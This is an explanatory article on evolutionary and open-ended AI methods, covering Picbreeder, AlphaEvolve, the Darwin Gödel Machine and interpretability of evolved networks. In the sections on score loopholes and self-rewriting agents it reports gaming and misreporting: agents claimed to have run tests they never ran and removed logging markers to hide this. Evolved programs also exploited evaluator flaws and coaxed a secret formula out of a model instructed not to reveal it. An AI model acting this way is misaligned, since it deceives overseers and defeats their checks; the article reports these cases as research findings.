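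Sakana AI reports finding cellular automata that are more open-ended than the Game of Life, in which people have built working computers. "More open-ended" here means only that their pictures keep changing more, as measured by the model, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build a computer in them. The company also says that ASAL cannot yet produce long evolutionary histories from a description. Berdica and colleagues, like ASAL, use a trained network to measure visual difference in their 2026 worlds.

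### What happened when models took over Picbreeder

Such judges are trained on human data, so they may recognise only what people have already found interesting. Sakana AI regards their agreement with human judgement as an advantage, because it lets researchers measure qualities they used to judge by eye. Researchers can check how close the agreement is against the thousands of human choices recorded on Picbreeder.

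Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and put a model that can interpret images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the place of its users. In each session, the model either branched an image from a sample of 100 or started afresh. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one image. The researchers had to fix the length of the sessions because the model otherwise published quickly and stopped. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated each version six times. Higher numbers are better in this table:

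| Who chose the images | Closeness to 1,824 common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model produced more recognisable images than chance did but hardly more varied ones. It repeatedly branched the same favourites and often published dozens of near-copies. Replacing a quarter of its choices within a session with random ones increased variety without making the images less recognisable, but the model still kept returning to its favourites. A longer memory did not help much either. When the model could see its last ten steps, several runs filled up with images of drink-can tops. The team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), lists the top-rated images from one such run,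 and all of them are can tops with the maximum rating.

The model also bred a car. Its published ancestors included a chrome bird, a driver's seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, while those of a car in the human archive included a face, an eye and a frog. Earle and colleagues conclude from such lineages that people take larger leaps. Two lineages are weak evidence, but they differ as one would expect if the model kept to themes it had already recognised.

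Another language model wrote the personalities, which were short instructions such as to search for the dry red of terracotta clay. With only ten personalities, each model tended to stick to its own theme, and the one assigned terracotta published many plain reddish squares. With 1,000, a model seldom found an image in the sample that fit its instruction and had to start from one made under a different instruction, which may explain the greater variety.

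The 1,000 personalities scored slightly higher than people on variety of captions. But between 10% and 20% of their images were dense, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. The researchers calculated the score from captions written by a model, so these patterns probably raised it by prompting many different captions, much as falling over raised the speed of Sims's creatures. The model's preferences here differed from the human preferences in its training data.

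These results apply to models from 2025, and newer models do not necessarily do better. Gemini 3 Pro had stronger fixations than Gemini 2.5 Pro and did worse. It is unclear why the grey patterns spread. To find out, Earle and colleagues suggest having a model caption each pattern several times. If the captions agreed, the pattern would probably suit a single preference. The researchers think the captions are more likely to differ, which could mean that many personalities shaped the pattern until it satisfied several of them at once.

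## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

In the Picbreeder experiment by Earle and colleagues, a model chose the images and random mutation changed them. In most recent systems, a language model instead changes the programs, and an automatic score determines which ones to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 method in which a model trained on code produced the mutations.

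### The loop

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns its score. The system then works roughly like this:

```
store the starting program and its score
repeat:
    pick some of the better programs from the store
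    write a prompt with the problem, these programs,
        their scores and any advice from the user
    ask a language model for a changed program
    run the new program and score it
    put it in the store if it is good enough
```

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the example of linking 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the whole network. Many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions, so a search among short programs tends to avoid untidy solutions that are only locally good.

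Asking a language model for a new program takes far longer than moving a line, so Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve search procedures. Each procedure had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best network found so far, and was scored on the network it ended with. One request to the model could then lead to millions of quick trials. Procedures that explored widely tended to do well early in a run, and ones that made fine adjustments did well later.

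### Why the mutations work better

Changing one random character in the line of code `y = 3*x + 2` might give `y = 3kx + 2`, which doesn't run. Ray had to design a special language for Tierra because ordinary machine code breaks just as easily. A language model is trained on a great deal of working code, so most of what it writes has valid syntax. It can also replace the linear formula with a nonlinear one and adjust the later code that depends on it.

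A language model can make several changes in one step, so the intermediate versions never have to survive. This matters when the changes help only in combination. In Avida, some populations reached the EQU function only through a mutation that was harmful when it first appeared. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), the winning program was 15 mutations from the start, and those mutations changed the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss function, among other parts.

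*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four similar systems. The best program was typically only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming contests. EQU evolved in 111 steps in the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the figures give an idea of how much a single edit can do.

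Most of those edits were less impressive. The most common kind adjusted a number already in the program. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made fewer of them. About 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines that the same run had deleted earlier. The model that bred Picbreeder images similarly kept returning to the ones it favoured.

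### What AlphaEvolve achieved

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the previous best method for this case, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. The team also applied the system to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%.

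The company also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers:

- A new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up that part of Gemini's training by 23% and cut the total training time by 1%.
- Changes to the low-level code for FlashAttention, a common component of language models, made it up to 32.5% faster.

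AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the second result slightly sped up the training of those models' successors. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check most of them, but anyone can check the matrix method by multiplying it out.

In the accompanying white paper, the team removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results got worse without evolution, when the model always started from the same program. They also got worse without the detailed background in the prompt and with only a small model.

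Georgiev and colleagues compared cheap and expensive models. One test problem concerned the greatest overlap between a curve and its mirror image as one slides across the other. The cheap model needed about twice as many requests as the expensive one, but it cost about a fifteenth as much for each unit of text it read and a thirtieth as much for each unit it wrote. It beat the published record for a few dollars, less than the expensive model cost. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs with a few cheap ones mixed in, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

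### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One of the researchers, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped develop AlphaEvolve, so this isn't an independent test. But they describe every problem they tried, including the failures, which collections of surprising results usually leave out.

| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
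| Points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Volume of a solid that can pass two bends in a three-dimensional corridor | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |
| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675 (proved optimal) | 1.533, with hints |
| Constant in an uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, such as those of Sendov and Crouzeix. This is weak evidence of the method's limits, because the conjectures may be true. Its failures to beat existing records are better evidence. For example, it beat no record for placing points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, although it did improve one for points in an equilateral triangle.

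In one case, the mathematicians thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality about polynomials, and expected the search to confirm it. Instead, the search found examples that fitted a slightly larger region. The mathematicians had overlooked the consequences of the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. They proposed two improved inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

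The main benefit was often that it saved effort. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. For a question about routing traffic around a ring, the previous record holder had checked hundreds of millions of specially structured cases. Georgiev and colleagues beat his record with hours of work instead of weeks. They think a clever hand-written program would eventually have beaten it too.

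### Loopholes in the score

Better mutations do not fix a flawed scoring method. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for a mathematical function without restricting its form, the search always ended with a highly irregular one. Their evaluator estimated an area under the function from a limited number of points, and the irregularities fell where they distorted the estimate, producing impossibly high scores.

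In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to trace the lower edge of a region by finding points inside it. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area below them. But the edge had upward bulges, and a straight line across a bulge passes below the true edge, which makes the area too small. For example, the area below the curve y = √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, but the area below a straight line joining its ends is only 1/2. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and scored better than the proven optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with ones that could never pass below the true edge, and the search then converged to the right answer.

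In the strangest exploit, the evolved programs extracted a hidden formula from a second language model. Their task was to identify the formula, and they could pay to ask a cheap model simple questions about it. That model was instructed never to reveal the formula, but some wordings led it to repeat the formula in its answer, and the best programs evolved to trigger this quickly. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the answers to yes and no, but the cheap model often answered incorrectly.

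A search can also overfit the evaluator without exploiting a bug in it. For a puzzle about tiling square grids, the prompt specified a method that worked at every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes such as 4, 9 and 16. One program was optimal at those sizes but unreliable at others. Pelleriti and colleagues found the same problem in programming contests when they rescored 30 runs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost about as many even though its public score had risen.

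### Does the evolution still matter?

A language model can also write programs without evolution. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first method samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, then prompts the model to write more using a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of score.

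Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the second method did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

In the six-bit example of a genetic algorithm, the whole rise in the average came from choosing good parents. When a language model proposed the mutations, a search that chose parents at random did about as well as one that selected the better ones. This is probably because the prompt specifies what to improve, so the model's proposals already tend towards better solutions. Random mutations have no such tendency, so improvement depends entirely on selection.

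AlphaEvolve may still gain from selection. On the problem of touching spheres in 11 dimensions, it reached 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the simple methods 438. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its prompts contained more expert knowledge, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of evolution. The white paper's test without evolution isolates that effect more directly, but on only two problems. Selection may therefore matter most in long searches on hard problems, where tests with a small budget would not reveal its effect.

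How people formulate a problem can matter more than the search method. For the uncertainty principle, AlphaEvolve's first result lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. Mathematicians had already published a bound of 0.3283 using another formulation, so the 2025 improvement was a record for only one formulation.

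Other groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which evolves programs in separate populations, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, which supports the claim that the results don't depend on Google's own system. Language models can now also do mathematics without evolution. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists several other approaches, including Donald Knuth's use of Claude Opus 4.6 on an open problem and Aletheia, a DeepMind system that has produced several papers with little human help.

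### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve's users decide how its programs are proposed and scored. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) instead evolves the coding agent that writes the programs. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies the prompts and the tools for reading and editing files. The model stays fixed, and each agent rewrites the surrounding code, including the code it uses to rewrite itself.

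The Darwin Gödel Machine's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on programming tasks instead. It keeps an archive of agents, selects parents from it, and has each parent write a modified version of itself. A child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

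On SWE-bench, a set of faults from real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version without an archive, in which every new agent came from the latest one, did worse because one bad change affected every later agent. This result fits the history of the Picbreeder car, which evolved from an alien face. A version in which the original agent wrote all the changes also did worse, which suggests that agents that were better at programming made better changes.

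Some of the gain may be luck, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky designs. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for the code around a model that solves mathematics problems. The winning designs lost much of their lead when the team tested them on new problems, and all of them did worse than taking the most common of several answers. Luck alone is not enough to explain a rise of 30 percentage points, but the best agent's score probably slightly overstates its ability.

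The team also reported that some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, so the researchers set the system to reduce such false claims. Their scoring code checked the log for markers that showed which tools an agent had used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The false claims continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. The researchers found the change because the archive recorded every modification.

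People still wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not alter them. Later systems loosen this restriction or use different rules. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by its whole line of descendants, which protects an agent that scores poorly but whose children do well.

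### Programs that fight each other

AlphaEvolve's problems stay the same while its programs improve. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs against a changing target in the game Core War. Programs called warriors share the memory of a virtual computer, and a warrior wins by making the others crash so that it is the last one running. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions or its own.

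In each round, a language model evolved a new warrior that had to beat all the earlier ones, as in fictitious self-play. Over many rounds, the warriors also got better against human-written warriors they had never met in training, which would not have happened if they had merely cycled through counter-strategies.

Core War warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. In the signalling games, isolated groups settled on different sets of signals because any set worked as well as another. Core War seems to reward some strategies more than others, which would push separate runs toward the same ones.

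But every run drew its mutations from a language model with the same tendencies, which could also make the results alike. The similarity grew over the rounds, though, whereas those tendencies alone would be expected to make the warriors resemble each other from the first round. Running the experiment with models from different companies would be a better test.

### How non-human are the solutions?

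Some of AlphaEvolve's answers clearly draw on existing human mathematics. When Georgiev and colleagues posed a well-known inequality whose best case is the bell curve, the model proposed the bell curve within one or two rounds. They disguised another problem, about how common prime numbers are, and said only that the hidden score was related to number theory. The programs still ended up using the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field. On a third problem, the search found a construction close to a published one that was not in the prompt but may have been in the model's training data.

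People also steered the search. For a problem about sets of points in a finite grid, AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers mentioned that a better size was possible. The programs then improved at once, although the researchers had not said how to reach that size. AlphaEvolve found the 112 points without an isosceles triangle after receiving advice that the solution was probably almost symmetrical and had most of its points near the edge. It consistently did much better when a specialist was using it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using the system and found that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead to valid solutions.

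Other results look much less human. The best answer to one problem about overlapping curves was a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is difficult to draw. For a problem about overlapping triangles, people had designed patterns that repeat at every scale, while AlphaEvolve's arrangements covered less area and had no such pattern. AlphaEvolve also improved a record for packing hexagons with a slightly asymmetrical arrangement, which a person then tidied up.

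In these cases the language model wrote a search procedure from fairly familiar methods, and the odd shapes came from millions of numerical trials inside it. As in older genetic algorithms, the results are odd because the search selects only for score, not for neatness. The model mostly made that search more efficient. Georgiev and colleagues judge the mathematics similarly. They found that AlphaEvolve did best on results that were already within reach but needed the right combination of standard ideas, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

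The code is often easier to read than an evolved neural network, and Google DeepMind says its engineers chose the scheduling rule partly for that reason. But readability depends on what the researchers ask for. Georgiev and colleagues say programs evolved only to find the best object were hard to interpret, so they ran separate experiments in which they asked for short, general programs. These programs were harder to evolve but produced some of the team's most interesting results, including a construction that led to a new paper by Terence Tao.

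The strongest claim that these systems produce strange designs is about hardware. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes an evolved circuit as counterintuitive but so efficient that it went into the company's next generation of AI chips. The company does not show the circuit, so outside engineers can't judge whether it is a new idea or a familiar trick in an unexpected place.

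## Can people work out how an evolved or population-trained agent does what it does?

Google DeepMind has not published its circuit, but Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published the wiring of a circuit he evolved on a real chip in the 1990s. He then tried to find out how it worked.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10-by-10 block of cells in the corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by changing bits in its memory. Each cell performs a simple logic operation and exchanges signals with its neighbours. A genome of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where its signals went.

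The circuit received a tone of either 1 or 10 kilohertz. It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson did not supply one. A cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to distinguish intervals about 100,000 times as long, which many people told him was impossible.

A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 loaded each circuit onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. The score was

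fitness = (1/10) · |k₁ · Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ · Σ i(10 kHz)|

where i is the output voltage added up over one burst, and each sum covers five bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal. Thompson set them so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would score nothing.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

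To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so according to the wiring diagram they should have had no effect. Most of the unconnected cells caused small errors when fixed, but one made the circuit much worse.

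The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the span of about 10°C the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

When he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. So the circuit was fitted to one part of the chip, but less tightly than retellings often suggest.

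### What later analysis explained

Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, took the circuit apart. They confirmed that it performed worse on another chip of the same model. By treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, they could divide the circuit into three parts, A, B and C, and follow most of what happened:

1. While the input is high, the feedback loops in A and B are cut off and settle within 20 billionths of a second. Part C holds the output steady.
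2. When the input drops, part A begins to oscillate. The way it starts depends on how long the input was high.
3. Parts B and C convert the beginning of that oscillation into a steady output, which is correct within 200 billionths of a second.

The unconnected cells were next to, or part of, the paths that carry signals from A to the other parts. The timing on those paths is critical, and varying the delays in a simulation produced similar errors. The cells therefore probably fine-tuned the timing.

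One step remained unexplained. The circuit was inactive while the input was high, yet something in it registered how long the input stayed high. During that time its power consumption dropped to the resting level, its internal signals did not change, and a detector built to catch extremely short pulses found none. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. Thompson and Layzell guessed that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the silicon, but they could not confirm it.

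They also traced the evolutionary record back to the first ancestor that responded to pulse length. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which could not tell the pulses apart, because the decisive mutation had changed something the diagram leaves out.

Even without knowing how the circuit measured time, Thompson and Layzell could say something useful about its reliability. They considered it very unlikely that the circuit would run well for months and then suddenly misbehave, because the high half of every input cycle resets it to the same logical state.

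### Why evolved systems can be hard to read

Engineers divide a machine into parts that they can understand separately, and restrict how those parts affect one another, because they couldn't otherwise keep track of the design. Selection doesn't require a design to be understandable. In Thompson's experiment, it favored any mutation that raised the score, even if the mutation made two distant cells depend on each other.

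Selection can also use side effects of the material. A logic gate is a group of transistors that designers operate only at its two extremes, but Thompson had not restricted the algorithm to those extremes. Jon Bird and Layzell later tried to evolve a circuit that oscillated, but some circuits instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Bird and Layzell found that even designs that kept to the rules often could not be explained by later analysis.

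Evolution also leaves remnants of earlier designs. Krcah's swimming creature kept its useless fin because mutation could not remove it. About half the cells in Thompson's corner of the chip had no path to the output. Most of these did nothing, but a few affected how the circuit worked, so an analyst could not safely ignore them all.

People can inspect an evolved system's history. Lenski and colleagues explained the EQU function in Avida by going through the ancestors of an organism that performed it, one mutation at a time. Biologists can't do this with an animal, and engineers who train a network by gradient descent seldom keep every intermediate version.

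### Signals whose meaning depends on the listener

Sometimes examining a single agent is not enough to explain what its behavior does. In the experiment by Floreano and colleagues, a robot's blue light near food attracted only robots whose colony used blue to signal food.

Researchers usually decode an invented signal by recording when agents send it. Suppose the valuable item is on the left in 100 rounds and on the right in another 100, and an agent sends symbol 3 in 90 of the "left" rounds and 10 of the "right" rounds. Reading symbol 3 as "left" and its absence as "right" is correct 90% of the time. With longer messages, researchers train a second network to predict the situation from the message.

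This shows what the message contains, but not whether the listener uses it, since the listener might see the item for itself. Researchers can test this by replacing symbol 3 with another symbol and checking whether the listener still goes left. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reports that some agents sent messages that matched their own next moves, and so looked meaningful, but their partners ignored them.

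A signal that works may not mean what it appears to mean. In *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), agents learned to tell each other which of two photographs they meant. The same agents also succeeded with pictures of random noise, which contain no objects, so they had apparently learned to compare low-level visual details rather than to name things like dogs or boats.

Restricting the agents can make their signals easier to decode. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about an object's colour, shape and style. With a large vocabulary, the agents solved the task using codes that had no separate words for these properties. They developed such words only when the researchers limited them to a few symbols and removed the answering agent's memory.

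Decoding tasks differ too much for an overall success rate to be meaningful. Decoding has worked best where researchers could list the possible meanings beforehand, as with food and poison. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues could recover the positions and values of items better than chance, which is much less than a full translation. Where speakers never imitated one another, as in one population studied by Toquebiau and colleagues, a researcher would need a separate dictionary for each speaker.

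### Reading the Capture the Flag agents

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for facts about the game in the internal activity of their Capture the Flag agents. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether it had seen its teammate recently, and whether it would soon be in the enemy base. For each question, they fitted a simple formula of the kind

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

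Here h is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one moment, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. The computer chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit recorded games. Researchers call such a formula a probe and keep it simple so that, if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the processing needed to extract the fact from the image.

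Many of the probes succeeded. One tested for whether both flags were lying away from their bases, which an agent can rarely see directly and has to infer from earlier events. Given one moment when this was true and one when it was false, the probe ranked them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 70% for a probe of an agent trained by simple self-play and 50% for guessing.

The result shows that the information was present in a form that was easy to extract, but not that the agent used it. A network may encode a fact only because it correlates with something else the network uses. To test whether the agent relied on the fact, researchers would have to change the corresponding activity and see whether the agent played differently. Probes also detect only what researchers think to test for. If an agent divided the game into situations that people have no name for, the probes would miss them.

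The professional game testers had gained a more practical understanding of the same agents by learning their habits through play, without seeing inside the networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The best evidence that evolution need not produce machines as hard to understand as Thompson's circuit comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures drawn by small networks. Kumar and colleagues took the network that draws a skull, converted it into a form suitable for gradient descent, gave it new random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical.

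These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture, with the colour of each pixel showing how active the neuron was there. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and continued through the later ones. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches, and the two halves of the face did not match until the final layer.

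Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network stores a regularity once and reuses it wherever it applies, and factored because the network keeps independent features separate. In the opposite kind, which they call a fractured entangled representation, the network stores the same idea in several disconnected places, and features that should be independent affect one another.

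A simple function illustrates the difference. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand that compute the absolute value of x, which is a V-shaped curve. Compare two ways of writing it:

- unified: y = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1
- fractured: y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x), with a = b = 1

Both give 2 for x = 2 and for x = −2. If k changes to 0.5, both values fall to 1 and the curve is still a V. If only a changes to 0.5, the curve becomes lopsided, with 1 on the right and 2 on the left. If a also controlled something unrelated, such as the colour of the line, the representation would be entangled as well.

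The weight-sweep test applies the same idea to the skull by gradually changing one weight, leaving the others alone, and drawing the picture at each step. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, the sweeps distorted the image in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected the sweeps shown in the paper, but they published the full set and found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

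The researchers also moved many weights at once in random directions, to test whether the gradient-trained network might be just as orderly when people look at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. That now seems less likely, because the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and the gradient-trained one did not.

The difference also affects how the networks behave when they learn something new. Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds on only part of the picture, for example until the skull's mouth opened, then trained them back, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the skull stayed intact in the bred network but gradually decayed in the gradient-trained one. When the new target was an X painted across one side, which doesn't fit the skull's structure, both networks forgot a lot.

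Most of the new targets in that experiment came from varying the bred networks' own weights, which gave those networks an advantage. The bred skull network still forgot less with two targets made in an image-editing program, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, but not every edited target the researchers tried worked equally well.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain the same kind of disorder. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Such errors are suggestive but weak evidence about internal organisation. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but as the skull example shows, correct output doesn't prove that a model is orderly inside either.

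### Can gradient descent produce orderly networks too?

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, a June 2026 reply by Do, Shah and colleagues, argues that gradient descent can also find solutions made of reusable parts, but only if the network has a suitable depth and the right connections.

They started from the observation that Picbreeder's networks have few connections. When they kept much of this wiring and retrained the other weights from random values, some of the symmetry returned. They then looked for a way to find suitable wiring without a bred network to copy:

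1. Train an ordinary, densely connected network to draw the picture.
2. Within each layer, find pairs of neurons whose pictures are nearly the same.
3. Remove one neuron of each pair, chosen at random.
4. Train the remaining network again, and repeat.

In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had clearer, more symmetrical pictures. To measure the improvement, the researchers changed each weight slightly and used a model that interprets images to check whether the result still showed a skull, a butterfly or an apple. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did.

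Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero on all three pictures, even though they left the same number of weights. The new method scored between 0.05 and 0.07 with one optimiser (the procedure that carries out gradient descent) and between 0.18 and 0.28 with a better one. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

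This is good evidence that gradient descent does not always produce disorganised networks, but weaker evidence that the resulting networks are as orderly as the bred ones. The score measures whether the picture remains recognisable, so a weight that does nothing passes as easily as one that opens the mouth. Fitting three pictures with one network destroyed the order again. Do and colleagues also tested only simple feed-forward networks, not the kind used for language.

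The paper's theory also needs more work. It puts an upper limit on the proportion of orderly solutions among all those a network could find. For a task with three parts and a network two layers deep and six neurons wide, the stated formula gives a limit of 0.56, but the paper's table gives 0.0026. The explanation of why gradient descent succeeds in such networks assumes a proportion close to 1. The experiments don't depend on the theory, but it can't explain them yet.

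A second response changes the training goal. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a small second network to compress the activity of the first and then reconstruct it. The first network minimises

total loss = task error + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets how much compressibility counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the first network gains by becoming more regular. When the researchers trained networks this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the neurons' pictures looked much more symmetrical than with ordinary training.

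They judged the butterfly by eye, but they also measured the effect of the extra goal in a small language-type network learning division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise the examples first and only much later solve new ones, which is called grokking. With the extra goal, the typical run reached 99% on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as one with only weight decay, the usual remedy, which keeps weights small. That comparison counts only the main network's steps, not the computation needed to train the second network. Also, a person may not be able to understand a pattern that a computer can compress.

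### Making agents easier to read

Researchers can design an agent to show which information it uses, rather than analysing it once it is finished. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020), Tang, Nguyen and Ha evolved agents that played a car-racing game and a game of dodging fireballs. The racing agent divided each image into 529 overlapping patches, ranked them by importance, and passed only the positions of the top ten to the part of the network that steered. People could see which parts of the image the agent was using by marking those patches on the screen.

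Choosing ten patches is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, which is a good reason to evolve such a network. The network had 3,667 weights and solved both games. In the racing game, the patches mostly lay along the edges of the road. The agent could still drive when the researchers changed the colours or added bars at the sides of the screen, because it had already been ignoring those areas.

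The display also made failures easy to diagnose. When a video of a cat replaced the grass, the patches moved to the cat and the car stopped following the road. But this kind of bottleneck shows only what information reaches the steering network. The network itself, which converted ten positions into steering, was as hard to interpret as any other.

Another remedy is to evolve source code, which people can read line by line. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve. One of its programs built a large set of points for a problem in combinatorics. The researchers read the code and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, a pattern they might never have noticed from a list of the points alone. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry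 and found a better result.

Code is no guarantee of clarity, though, as the hard-to-read programs that Georgiev and colleagues got from AlphaEvolve show.

People can sometimes also learn directly from a network that nobody designed to be readable. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activity for candidate concepts, which were directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

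Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better the second time. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The grandmasters also learned from example moves, and nobody could give them a definition of what they had learned. But the experiment is a demanding test of understanding, because people had to use the knowledge themselves.

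### What makes an evolved agent legible

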